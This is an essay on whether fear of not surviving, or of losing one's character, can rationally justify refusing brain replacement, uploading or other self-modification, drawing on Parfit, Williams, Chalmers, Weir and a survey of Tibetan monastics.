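# Whether fear of changing one's identity can rationally justify refusing self-modification

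## Two fears about being changed, and what could justify acting on them

Self-modification is a change to one's own mind, body or values that one could choose or refuse. Some forms are ordinary medicine, such as antidepressants or electrodes implanted in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease. Others exist only in philosophers' examples, such as replacing a whole brain with an artificial one. People refuse such changes for many reasons, including side effects and cost, but some say they fear that they would no longer be themselves. In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics warned that people who use biotechnology to improve themselves risk "turning into someone else". The philosopher David DeGrazia quotes this warning in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity* (2005) and argues that much of the worry comes from confusing two meanings of "identity".

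Suppose a surgeon offers to replace the ageing tissue of a woman's brain overnight with artificial parts that do the same work but do not wear out, so that she can expect to live for another century. She hesitates because she has two fears. The first is the fear of not surviving, since she may cease to exist when the surgeon makes the change. The second, which concerns the longer term, is the fear of losing one's character. Even if she survives, her traits, attachments or values may change so much that the person alive in fifty years is not her in any way she cares about.

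Earlier patients' reports can't settle the question about tomorrow, because whoever wakes up will say that she went to sleep and feels fine, and an exact copy of the woman would say the same. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, Eric Olson imagines a duplicating machine. One person steps in, two people wake in indistinguishable boxes with the same apparent memories, and neither can tell which of them is the original. Answering the woman requires a theory of what a person is and the medical facts about what the operation leaves in place. The question about fifty years from now is much more a matter of observation. Earlier patients and their families can say whether the patients still love the same people and believe in the same causes, and a long enough study could count how many do.

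Reassuring her about one fear does not help with the other. Even if the surgeon could prove that she will survive, she might change so much that her husband would no longer know her. A promise that all her traits will last would be little comfort if the person who had them were a copy of her.

### Two meanings of "identity"

Numerical identity means being the same individual at two different times, no matter how much one's qualities change. DeGrazia gives the example of a car that deteriorates and gets some new parts but remains the same car. Character identity consists of the traits, values and self-understanding that answer the question "Who am I?" An adolescent in an identity crisis is unsure of her character identity, though she still knows which individual she is.

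Ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish the two. When a woman loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in temperament, her friends may say that she has become a different person. As Olson points out, the remark presupposes that she still exists. Her friends mean that she is now a different sort of person, which is a claim about her character and doesn't imply that she has died.

DeGrazia finds the same equivocation in an argument against enhancement: the technology alters a person's identity; altering a person's identity is highly problematic; so the technology is highly problematic. The first premise is true of character identity, but the second is safe to assume only of numerical identity, since ending someone's existence is plainly serious. DeGrazia's targets include the bioethicist Walter Glannon, who had argued that gene therapy for cognitive or emotional disorders could alter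 a patient's identity through time. DeGrazia replies that the patient will remember life before the treatment and keep most of her intentions and attitudes, so she is the same individual on any serious theory.

That refutes one argument, but a critic may mean character identity in both premises. The reasoning is then valid, and the critic must still explain why a change of character would be bad for a person who agreed to it, which no theory of survival can explain.

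### What it takes to survive

Plato and Descartes answered that a person is an immaterial soul and survives for as long as the soul does. Some philosophers reject the soul but still hold that survival is a further fact, beyond all the facts about body and mind. People who hold either view usually think the woman's question about tomorrow has a definite yes or no answer. On these views, the surgeon's scans and her own later memories could at most be evidence for that answer, and could not make it true.

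Reductionism about identity is the view that a person's persistence consists only in physical and psychological continuities, with no further fact. Derek Parfit, its best-known defender, argues for it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), beginning with the chapter *What We Believe Ourselves to Be*. Parfit compares a person to a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old rules do not cover the case, there may be no answer to whether this is the same club, even though anybody who knows what the members did knows all there is to know. Parfit thinks that "Am I about to die?" could lack an answer in the same way in some imaginary cases. Most people find that very hard to believe about themselves, and people who fear not surviving usually assume that the question must have an answer.

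Reductionists disagree about which kinds of continuity our survival depends on. On the organism account, each of us is a human animal and exists as long as that animal is alive. This implies that we were once fetuses and could go on existing in a permanent coma. It also implies that a patient survives a pill or an implant that transforms the personality, as long as it doesn't kill them. DeGrazia, who defends this account, concedes that few of us would value existing without any psychological capacities, but warns against confusing what we value about existing with what we need in order to exist.

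On the embodied-mind account, we survive as long as our brain lasts and remains capable of conscious experience, even if we lose our memories and character. Jennifer Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, supports this with a story from Bernard Williams. A captive learns that his captors will erase the contents of his mind, feed false memories to whoever remains, and then torture that individual. Hawkins thinks it makes perfect sense for the captive to fear the torture, and concludes that we can survive the loss of all our psychological features. Philosophers who hold that we are essentially persons, meaning beings with certain complex mental capacities, reject this conclusion. Marya Schechtman (2017), in *Personal identity*, mentions related minimalist views on which the continuation of bare sentience is enough. For the woman considering artificial parts, the embodied-mind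 account is the least reassuring of the physical accounts, because the surgeon plans to replace her brain.

On the psychological-continuity account, survival depends on links between mental states. Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having an earlier belief, desire or trait. It comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when a person keeps, from one day to the next, at least half as many direct links as almost everyone keeps in real life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, and it can persist when no direct links remain between the ends of the chain.

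Olson gives a standard example of why the difference matters. A student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer, she remembers paying it. In old age, she remembers her law career but nothing of her youth. The old woman has hardly any direct link to the student, but if she is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, then she must be the student. Numerical identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not, so Parfit bases the psychological criterion of survival on continuity. The criterion also requires that the chain not branch into two people and that it have the right kind of cause.

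The condition about causes matters for self-modification. The wider versions accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all, but the narrowest requires psychological links to have their normal causes. Parfit says that, on this version, continuity of character would fail if radical and unwanted changes came from "direct tampering with the brain". His wording doesn't settle whether it would also fail if the patient wanted the radical changes, as people who are offered an implant usually do.

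Philosophers are unlikely to agree on one of these accounts soon. Olson reports that most who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century have endorsed some psychological account, but that no view is dominant on the underlying question of what we are. A person who has to decide about an operation cannot wait for philosophers to settle the question.

### What makes someone the person they are

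Theories of character identity instead explain what makes someone who she is. Many of them, drawing on the work of Harry Frankfurt, start from a person's core values. On these views, who someone is depends on the commitments she endorses when she reflects, not on her passing desires. The woman with the artificial parts therefore loses her character identity to the extent that she stops caring about what she now holds most important, even if she is still just as witty and as bad at arithmetic.

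Narrative theories, whose main defenders include Schechtman, start from the story a person tells herself about what has happened to her and why. The story leaves out most of her life and keeps the events, good and bad, that make sense of the rest. These theories can tolerate a large change of values if the change has an intelligible place in the story. Bastian Steuwer's *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (2020) discusses the conversion of St Paul, who set out for Damascus as a persecutor of Christians and became one himself. His core values changed about as sharply as they could, but his life still forms a clear narrative with a single disruption.

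Neither kind of theory specifies how much change turns an old self with some new features into a new self, as Hawkins complains. This may be a serious gap in a theory of the self, but it undermines the fear less, because a person can dread a large loss of character without deciding whether the result would count as a new self.

### Whether identity is what matters

Most people assume that their special concern for a future person depends on that person being them. David Shoemaker's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from this assumption. Parfit rejects it. He argues from imaginary cases of copying and dividing people that connectedness, continuity or both matter, whatever their cause, and that numerical identity does not. A woman who accepted this would ask how the person who wakes up tomorrow will be related to her, instead of whether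 she will exist.

It would also bring her two fears closer together. Parfit argues that continuity alone is not enough for us. Suppose I know that in two days I will remember only tomorrow's experiences. My memory would still be continuous from each day to the next, but most of us would deeply regret the loss. We would also regret ceasing to love the people we love, or giving up the aims we have lived by. If these direct links to our past are part of what makes survival worth wanting, then a change of character takes away some of what we hoped to get by surviving.

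Steuwer objects that "what matters" is ambiguous here. Such changes matter to us, and the thought of Alzheimer's disease frightens many people, but it does not follow that we would care less about ourselves once the changes had happened. If someone learned that she would develop Alzheimer's and then be tortured, the news of the torture should horrify her as much as if she were going to stay well, and far more than news of a stranger's torture. Steuwer compares this to parents, who badly want their children to be happy and successful but do not stop loving them when they turn out to be neither. Steuwer seems right about the torture. A person can therefore fear losing her character as a misfortune that will happen to her, without also thinking that it will happen to somebody else.

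### What it would take to justify a refusal

To say that a fear rationally justifies a refusal can mean at least four things, and they are progressively harder to establish.

It may mean that the fear fits its object. Andrea Scarantino and Ronald de Sousa, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion, count fear as fitting when its object is dangerous. A swimmer's fear of a shark beside her is fitting. If the shark is a realistic model steered by marine biologists, her fear is unfitting but still warranted, because she sees all the signs of danger. Fear of flying is unfitting because crashes are extremely unlikely. Sam Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, adds that the strength of the emotion must be proportionate. Someone may correctly judge that a thing is mildly dangerous and still overreact, if she can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away.

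The fear of not surviving fits if the operation would end the woman's existence or carries a real risk of doing so. This assumes that ceasing to exist is a proper thing to fear. Epicurus and Lucretius denied this, but Samuel Scheffler, in *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, defends the more common view that fear of death is reasonable. Theories of survival differ so much that her fear of having her brain replaced could well be warranted even if the true theory implies that she would survive. A fear that a mild antidepressant will end one's existence would hardly be warranted.

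The danger is less obvious when someone fears losing their character. Robert Pál-Wallin argues in *Affective Engagement* that we can only settle whether an emotion is fitting by looking at the particular agent's cares and commitments. On that view, a woman who has built her life around music may fittingly fear a change that would leave her indifferent to it, while a neighbour who doesn't care about music has nothing to fear from the same change. On the more common view, fear is fitting only if there is real danger, so the woman's caring about music would not be enough, and the change would have to threaten something of value.

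A fear may also be evidence of a real loss that the person senses but cannot yet describe. There are two reasons to doubt that this evidence is very good. Hawkins observes that part of valuing something is thinking one is right to value it, so ceasing to value it will look like a mistake whether or not it would be bad for the person. And Parfit points out that natural selection would have produced concern for one's own future even if that concern were unjustified, so the fact that everyone has it is not evidence that it is justified. A fear of being changed may have a similar origin. It can still be useful, because on a view that Scarantino and de Sousa describe, fear prompts people to find out whether they are in danger. A patient's fear of an implant can lead her to ask what happened to other patients, and their answers are better evidence than her fear.

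The next claim is that a real loss would give the woman a prudential reason to refuse, meaning one that comes from her own good rather than from morality. A mother who refuses a treatment because her children need the patience she has now may have an excellent reason, but it is a moral one, and the treatment might still be good for her. Hawkins grants that we ordinarily suppose we have some reason to resist too much change to who we are, but asks why staying the same should have any general value for the person. She suggests that when identity matters, it is because some of the goods in a person's life depend on their remaining who they are. If that is right, the woman has to say what she would lose, because the fact that she would be different is not enough to justify refusing.

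Finally, the reason to refuse has to outweigh the benefits of the change. Parfit imagines that hypnosis removes five unwanted features: untidiness, laziness, a fear of flying, a nicotine addiction and all memories of a wretched life. Connectedness drops a good deal, but the improvement more than makes up for it. A real loss can still be worth bearing for a large benefit, such as an extra century of life.

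All this concerns whether a person has good reasons to refuse, which is separate from whether she has a right to. A competent adult has a right to refuse brain surgery for a bad reason, or for none, even if her surgeon thinks her fear is foolish. That right doesn't show that her fear is well founded, and arguing that the fear is groundless doesn't justify overriding her refusal.

A refusal can also be permissible without being required. If the considerations are closely balanced, or cannot be compared precisely, she may reasonably say no, and another patient with the same prospects may reasonably say yes. Refusal is required when accepting would be a mistake. People who appeal to identity against a new technology often want to show that refusal is required, but a fear that merely makes refusal reasonable does not show that.

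Any argument for refusing self-modification also has to account for the fact that growing up changes people at least as deeply as most of the procedures they fear. By thirty, nearly everyone has replaced the loves and ambitions they had at seven and forgotten most of their life at that age. Few adults seem to regret this or think they should have prevented it if they could. Steuwer notes that even people who are content with themselves and cannot name anything they would change still want to develop and grow. Someone who refuses an implant because it would change her values over the next twenty years has to explain why she does not mind that they also changed over the last twenty.

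## Replacing the brain: the fear of not surviving

The surgeon might first offer the woman only half of the operation, which Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, calls a "hemisphere upgrade". Surgeons replace half of a patient's brain with powerful silicon circuits, and someone wakes up with the other half and many of the patient's psychological traits. Before the operation, the patient will naturally ask whether she will be that person. It seems that either she will experience waking up or somebody else will, and it is hard to see what an outcome in between could be.

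Weir's other examples involve uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. In single uploading, technicians transfer a person's psychological states to one computer. In double uploading, they transfer the same states to two.

These examples assume that silicon could do the work of neurons and that the result would be conscious, and nobody knows whether either is true. Chalmers (2014) argues for the second assumption in *Mind Uploading*. If a patient's neurons were replaced one at a time with circuits that had exactly the same inputs and outputs, the patient's behaviour would never change. If consciousness were lost, it would either vanish when a single tiny part was replaced or fade while the patient sincerely reported that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would remain. Philosophers who think that only living tissue can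 be conscious disagree. If they are right, nobody would be conscious after an upload, and the fear of not surviving is fitting whichever theory of identity is true.

### How the theories answer "will that be me?"

Suppose that whoever wakes up is conscious. If the woman is a soul, she survives the hemisphere upgrade as long as her soul stays with her body, and she survives single uploading if it moves to the computer. After double uploading, her soul might be in either machine or in neither, and no test of the machines could show where it was.

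On the organism account, she survives the upgrade if the brain parts that regulate breathing and circulation keep the animal alive. A computer is not that animal, so she doesn't become the upload in either kind of uploading. If the technicians leave her body unharmed, she survives in that body. The embodied-mind account has similar implications for a different reason. Half a brain can probably sustain her consciousness through the upgrade, though a defender of the account has to say how much of the original brain is enough. An upload keeps none of the original brain, so it doesn't preserve her.

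On the psychological-continuity account, whether she survives the upgrade depends on how many of her memories, intentions and traits carry over. Near the threshold, the choice between "she survived" and "she didn't" is partly arbitrary. She survives single uploading if any reliable cause of continuity is enough, but not if continuity needs its normal cause, the continued existence of her brain. Double uploading creates two uploads that are not identical to each other, so they cannot both be identical to her. Neither has a better claim than the other, so it seems that neither is her, which is why the account requires that the chain of continuity not branch. Whether she wakes up in Computer 1 therefore depends on whether a technician also used Computer 2, which could be in another city.

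Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. If uploading destroys her brain, the upload is her closest continuer, so she survives as the upload. If uploading leaves her brain intact, she survives in her original body and the upload is a copy.

So the same procedure can be survival on one theory and death on another. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, of whom 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view. The survey included a question about teletransportation, though not about uploading. In teletransportation, a machine destroys someone's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% death. Even among those who favoured a psychological view, 22% called it death.

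### The prisoner who expects to be tortured

Hawkins defends the embodied-mind account using a captive from Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970). Williams begins with a story that supports the opposite conclusion. Two people, A and B, enter a machine that moves the information in each brain into the other. Beforehand, the experimenter says that one of the resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and asks A and B to choose selfishly who gets which. A asks for the money to go to the person with B's body. If the experimenter tortures that person instead, the victim, who has A's memories, will protest that this is not what he chose. A and B seem to have exchanged bodies, and each seems to have been right to care where his memories were going.

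Williams then retells the same events, this time including only what A is told about his own future. A's captor says that he will torture A tomorrow, and A is terrified. The captor adds that by then A will have forgotten the warning, then that A will have forgotten everything else he now remembers, then that A will seem to remember a different past, and finally that this past will belong to a living person and be copied from that person's brain. None of these additions seems to give A a reason to stop being afraid. A person can wake from an accident with total amnesia and still be in great pain, and torture would still hurt someone who had gone mad and believed that he was George IV.

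Physical pain matters to the argument because it depends little on character or belief. Someone terrified of heights who learns that he will be on a mountain tomorrow loses his reason for fear if he also learns that his phobia will be cured tonight. But no change of character makes torture much less nasty. Williams therefore thinks that A can expect to feel the pain whatever happens to his psychology, unless the change leaves him unable to feel pain.

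Defenders of the psychological account will want to say that at some point the victim stops being A. To find that point, Williams sets out six versions of what happens before the torture:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories, and his character changes.
3. A's character changes, and he acquires fictitious memories.
4. The new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. They are copied from B's brain, which leaves B unharmed.
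6. B also receives A's character and memories.

A surely has reason to fear the torture in the first version. The fifth and sixth versions differ only in what happens to somebody else, not in what happens to A's body and brain. A critic may answer that in the sixth version A has moved to B's body. But the victims in the two versions are exactly alike, so if the victim in the sixth is not A, the victim in the fifth isn't either. The critic must then say that A has ceased to exist by the fifth version, and identify the step that killed him.

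Williams argues that calling the middle versions borderline cases may satisfy an observer but is no use to A. If I know that one of five people will be hurt, I can be half afraid and half hopeful, because events will settle whether it is me. But if it is conceptually undecidable whether I am the victim, nothing will ever settle it. Fear would then be neither appropriate nor inappropriate, and Williams can't find any emotion that would suit the prospect.

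The dread is some evidence that we could survive without our psychology, but Williams treats it cautiously. He finds both stories convincing and says he is not at all clear which choice would be wise. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, describes the puzzle as one where imagining the case from the first-person point of view supports bodily continuity, while imagining it from the third-person supports psychological continuity. The way the story is told evidently affects which theory seems obvious. The prisoner also keeps his brain throughout, so his story gives the woman who is about to lose hers little reason to think she would survive.

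### Spectra and branches

Parfit built on Williams's example. The University of Notre Dame's lecture slides *Are you a psychological thing?* quote his version, in which a callous neurosurgeon operates on Parfit while he is conscious and in pain. One switch gives Parfit amnesia, a second gives him Napoleon's apparent memories, and a third gives him Napoleon's character. He sees no reason to expect any of the switches to end his pain. But he treats the case as one end of a psychological spectrum, along which the surgeon changes anything from none to all of a person's memories and traits. The resulting person would be Parfit in the first few cases but not in the last. Parfit thinks that in many of the cases between, the question of whether that person would be him has no answer.

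A similar spectrum of cases poses a problem for physical theories. In Parfit's *A Response*, scientists replace some proportion of his cells with exact duplicates. With 1% replaced, the result is clearly Parfit. With 100% replaced, the process amounts to teletransportation, and most of us would say that the result is only a replica. If there were a sharp line somewhere between, one cell would make the difference between life and death. The Notre Dame slides compare this to a benefactor adding a cent a second to a poor professor's account for ten years, until it holds about $3.1 million. The professor becomes rich, but not at any particular second.

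The hemisphere upgrade falls near the middle of the physical spectrum, except that the new parts are silicon instead of duplicate cells. For Parfit, "Will it be me?" is then as empty a question as whether the revived club is the old one. Believers in souls can reply that the soul departs at some exact point. The spectra don't refute this, but they do show that a definite answer requires accepting a point that nobody could detect.

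Branching raises a different problem. In Parfit's example, surgeons transplant each half of his brain into the body of a different brother, and both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. He cannot be both, since they are two different people, and there is no reason to identify him with one rather than the other. If he is neither, he has ceased to exist, even though he would have survived if only one transplant had worked. Parfit finds it absurd to regard this as like death, and infers that identity is not what matters in survival.

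The Notre Dame slides turn this into a numerical choice. After a terrible accident, a patient can have surgeons try to transplant one half of her brain or both. If each transplant has an independent 80% chance of success, one attempt gives her an 80% chance of surviving. With two attempts, she survives only if exactly one succeeds, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. But the chance that at least one person wakes up with her memories and character rises to 96%. Someone who cared only about identity should refuse the second attempt. Most people would want it, which is a good reason to think they care about something besides identity.

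A replica may not always be as good as survival. In the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner sends Parfit's blueprint to Mars without destroying him. He learns that he is about to die, while his replica, in good health, promises to look after his children and finish his book. Parfit thinks this is about as good as ordinary survival, but admits he finds that hard to believe. The fear of not surviving is most persuasive in cases like this, where the original is still alive and about to die.

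### Replacing the brain slowly

Chalmers uses a similar case to argue against uploading. Technicians upload Dave without harming him, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to keep Dave's claim to his possessions and friends, which suggests that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is only a copy while the old brain exists, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

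Chalmers contrasts this with an argument from gradual replacement. Suppose that every month surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon that does the same work. After the first month he is surely still Dave. If he is the same person each month as he was the month before, then he is still Dave after 100 months, when his brain is wholly artificial, because identity is transitive. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing 1% of a brain could kill someone. The steps could also be as small as a single neuron, and people lose neurons every day without anyone thinking that they have died.

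He adds that Dave could be conscious throughout. If Dave's consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next, there seems to be a single stream from beginning to end, and so a single person. The surgeons could work faster, over hours, minutes or seconds, and eventually replace everything at once. If the slow procedure preserves Dave, it isn't obvious why the instant one wouldn't.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and would accept it if the alternative were life in an increasingly slow biological body. He also leans towards optimism about instant destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate to undergo it. One reason to treat the two differently is that identity may need intermediate stages to carry it from one system to the next. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* also defends the gradual procedure, by appealing to immanent causation,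 in which a thing's earlier states bring about its own later ones.

Weir objects that the argument from small steps would also show that a person could survive having their whole brain replaced with Lego. A person could probably survive having 1% of their brain replaced with a Lego brick, since people survive comparable injuries, but nobody could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, do the work of neurons, but that difference helps only if doing the same work is enough to preserve identity, which the argument is supposed to show. Weir also reports two objections from Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider. The first is that friends and relatives, whom Chalmers expects to regard the patient as the same person, would do the same with any replica they couldn't tell from the original. The second is that there could be conscious experience at every moment even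 if the early experiences belonged to the patient and the later ones to a successor.

These objections seem to show that going slowly doesn't guarantee survival, but it may still be the best precaution available. Someone who thinks psychological continuity is enough for survival has little to fear from the slow procedure, and someone who thinks the brain or the soul is essential has no obvious reason to prefer the fast one.

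Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, is more cautious. She argues that before enhancing yourself you should find out which of your properties are essential, meaning those you cannot lose without ceasing to exist. Knowingly giving one up, even for superhuman intelligence, would be "tantamount to suicide", because someone else would have the enhanced mind. A materialist about persons must keep the same material, and a believer in souls must consider whether the enhanced body would keep the same soul. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "patternism", an updated psychological account, allows new material but requires that memories and the mind's overall configuration last. According to Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, Schneider doubts that even patternism can secure survival for people who plan to alter their memories and values radically, or who expect several copies of themselves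 to exist.

### Weir's dilemma

Transhumanists hope that technology will free people from ageing, disease and the limits of human intelligence. Many want to become posthumans, beings so enhanced they are no longer clearly human, by uploading or by replacing their nervous systems. Weir argues that the usual case for doing so depends on two incompatible views of identity. Becoming posthuman is supposed to be desirable because we would escape death and enjoy a much better life, which assumes that we have a large stake in our own future existence. If Parfit is right, that assumption makes sense only on the intuitive view, on which identity is a further fact. But the argument that we could survive the change relies on reductionism, since it treats a person as a pattern of memories and dispositions that silicon could preserve.

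One way out is to remain a reductionist and argue that survival matters anyway. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but is indifferent to square-faced, six-sided solids. When he learns that cubes are such solids, he should start to value the solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Sosa thinks reductionists should likewise value non-branching continuity. Weir answers with someone who treasures amethyst because he believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, he can reasonably value it less.

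Which comparison is better depends on what people want from survival. Amethyst disappoints its owner because it doesn't keep him sober. If the woman wants to live so she can finish a novel and see her son married, learning that reductionism is true doesn't spoil those hopes. If she wanted some deep fact about herself to continue, she has lost what she cared about. Weir's reply works well against the second motive but much less well against the first.

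Other reductionist replies have trouble with branching. Mark Johnston argues that identity matters in ordinary life, but that in bizarre cases we may reasonably extend our self-concern to people who aren't us. Weir points out that uploading is one of those bizarre cases. David Lewis holds that in double uploading there were two people all along, who shared their early stages and both survive. Parfit replies by imagining that someone later destroys Computer 2. The second person then ceases to exist, although someone psychologically continuous with that person lives on in Computer 1. So wanting continuity still differs from wanting to survive, and Lewis concedes that in such a case it is rational to want only continuity.

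Transhumanists can instead adopt the intuitive view and try to show that the person who wakes up would be them. Weir thinks Chalmers's argument is the best attempt to show this, but that it fails. More computing power would not help, because on this view no amount of physical and psychological data settles where a person has gone. Religious believers can rely on God to get them to the next world, but transhumanists have only technology. The sensible course would be to change as little as possible, to avoid accidentally replacing oneself.

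The remaining option is to give up on personal survival and value the continuities for their own sake. Hughes, a transhumanist who thinks the self is an illusion, gives up personal identity altogether. Weir expects few people to want digital replicas that aren't them, and finds the idea rather unsettling. People who value the continuities also have a reason to prefer enhancements that preserve as much of their present psychology as possible.

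This is a problem for enthusiasts, but it doesn't show that a frightened patient should refuse. If the intuitive view is true, she has a great deal to gain from the operation but may lose everything. If reductionism is true and Parfit is right about what follows from it, she has both less to gain than she was promised and less to fear.

### Choosing without knowing which theory is true

A patient who cannot decide which theory of identity is right can still ask how likely she would have to be to survive for the operation to be worth accepting. Suppose the woman has 30 healthy years left, and the operation would give her 300 if she survives it and none if she doesn't. If she accepts, her expected years are 300 times her chance of surviving, so she breaks even at 30/300, or 10%. With only one year left, she would break even at 1/300, or about 0.3%.

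Her chance of surviving depends on both whether the surgery works and which theory of personal identity is true. If the surgery has an 80% chance of working, and she is 15% confident in the theories on which she would then survive, her overall chance is 12%. By this calculation she should accept the surgery, even though she thinks it will very likely kill her.

Many people will think this result shows that something is wrong with the sum, and it does make some large assumptions. It treats every year as equally valuable, so the last ten of 300 years matter as much as the first ten. If value instead grows with the square root of the number of years, so that four times the years are worth twice as much, the break-even chance rises to about 32% with 30 years left and about 6% with one. The sum also assumes that the extra years would be exactly as good as ordinary ones, and that her death would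 harm only her.

It also assumes that nothing is gained by waiting. If the clinic will keep its offer open, she can live 29 of her 30 years and accept in the last, which gives her 29 years for certain and the same chance of 300 afterwards. With an even chance of surviving the operation, waiting is better unless the risk that the clinic withdraws the offer is more than about 19%. She might also learn something in the meantime, as surgeons improve the procedure. This seems to me the best reason for a healthy person to refuse, though it only justifies postponing the operation.

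Weir's dilemma also affects the calculation, because the theory on which she survives may be one on which survival matters less. Suppose that she survives the operation only if reductionism is true, and that a future year then has some fraction *k* of the value it has on the intuitive view. The break-even confidence in reductionism is 1/(1 + 9*k*). This is the original 10% when *k* is 1, about 18% if future years matter half as much, and about 53% if they matter a tenth as much. A single figure for the chance of survival leaves out *k*, though it isn't clear how anyone could measure it.

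Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that uploading would be irrational even for someone who was 80% confident of surviving. The doubt comes from John Searle's view that computers manipulate symbols without understanding anything, which would make an upload a mindless replacement. If uploading offers an 80% chance of living 300 years, its expected value is 240 years, eight times the 30 years that someone who refuses would have. Agar rejects these figures. He expects that by the time uploading is possible, safer treatments will already be extending lives without replacing brains, so people will have much more than 30 years to lose by uploading. He also thinks that more modest enhancements will satisfy most of the desires people actually have. Few of us would exchange a one-in-ten chance of $1 million for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the expected winnings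 are the same.

At 80%, refusal is right only if what she keeps by refusing is worth more than 240 of the 300 years. That could be true if safe treatments already offered several centuries, and Agar's argument depends heavily on their arriving first. He allows that uploading could be rational for someone dying of an untreatable disease. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) imagines a similar case, in which a crash victim with hours to live must choose between uploading and a dangerous brain transplant. Taveira argues for uploading, reasoning that psychological continuity constitutes identity. The victim has almost nothing to lose and only has to decide which procedure offers the better chance.

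Agar sometimes writes as if any uncertainty were enough to make uploading irrational. Neil Levy objects in *Searle's wager* that no one can follow a principle of avoiding every action that might entail death, because too many actions fall under it. Levy is right, since even crossing a road to buy a newspaper carries some risk of death. The possibility of death gives the woman a reason to refuse, but whether that reason is sufficient depends on how likely death is and what she would give up by refusing.

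### Whether reductionism calms the fear

Parfit found that reductionism about personal identity weakened his concern about his own death, at least for a time. He distinguishes direct concern about our own future, such as the dread of pain and death, from derivative concern, which comes from caring about other things, such as protecting the people we love. Reductionism doesn't affect derivative concern but may weaken direct concern. He writes that reconvincing himself of the arguments "for a while stuns my direct concern". Instead of thinking that he would die, he could think that after a certain time no experiences would be connected in certain ways to his present ones. Described that way, his death seemed to disappear. When he forgot the arguments, his old belief came back.

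Parfit's reasoning is less soothing than it sounds, because he claims that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. On his view, the deep further fact that we fear losing was never there. If he is right, the woman has no more reason to dread the operation than an ordinary night's sleep. She could respond by fearing the operation less or by starting to worry about going to sleep. Parfit thinks the first response is the reasonable one, since it makes little sense to mourn something that never existed. But someone who is only 60% confident in reductionism should still keep a good part of her fear.

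*Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) looked for the calming effect in Tibetan Buddhists, whose religion teaches something close to Parfit's view. Tibetan Buddhism holds that there is no persisting self and that understanding this should relieve the fear of death. The researchers surveyed Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. They asked how connected people felt to their future selves, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same), and whether they believed in an unchanging core self, from 1 to 7. Four items on a longer questionnaire measured fear of self-annihilation, also from 1 to 7. One was about being frightened of dying a year from now because of "the loss and destruction of the self". Nearly 1,600 people answered the questionnaire, 300 of them monastics.

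In another task, participants imagined that they and a stranger would both die in six months, and that they had the only dose of a medicine. It could give either the participant six more months or the stranger anything from a month or less to more than five years. The last column of the table shows how many participants would keep the medicine however much time it would give the stranger.

| Group | Connectedness (0–100) | Core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
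|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | Christian 3.11, nonreligious 3.33 | Christian 25.7%, nonreligious 31.2% |

The monastics denied the self most firmly and were by far the most afraid of losing it. Nichols and colleagues had predicted the opposite, as Buddhist teaching would suggest. When 30 senior scholars were asked to answer as a good Buddhist should, they gave an average fear of 2.23. Almost all the monastics (95%) said they used the no-self doctrine to cope with the prospect of death. They believed in an afterlife at least as much as the other groups did, so disbelief doesn't explain their fear. They also weren't more afraid of death in general. Their scores on the whole questionnaire,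 which also covered topics such as the effect on one's family and punishment after death, were similar to those of most other groups.

The study compared groups and did not change anyone's beliefs, so it cannot show that denying the self makes people more afraid. Monastics differ from other people in many ways, and those in the study all belonged to one Buddhist tradition. The choices about medicine were hypothetical, and a monastic might think his own life would do more good than a stranger's. But the size of the difference makes it hard to believe that accepting the doctrine is enough to remove the fear.

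The researchers attribute this to remembering and imagining our own experiences, which gives us a strong sense of being the same person over time, whatever we believe. They point to a Tibetan classic, *The Life of Milarepa*, in which the author describes finding his mother's bones years earlier and being overcome with grief, and writes about it as something that happened to him. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate grasping at the self, which they think only prolonged meditation can dislodge. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study didn't test whether meditation works. If a woman has accepted Parfit's arguments and is still terrified on the morning of her operation, no argument may have been able to remove her terror, and it is weak evidence that the arguments were wrong.

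## Living for centuries with a changing character

Suppose the woman accepts the artificial brain, survives the operation and no longer doubts that she survived. She can expect to live for centuries, but she still fears that she will gradually turn into someone whose life means nothing to her now.

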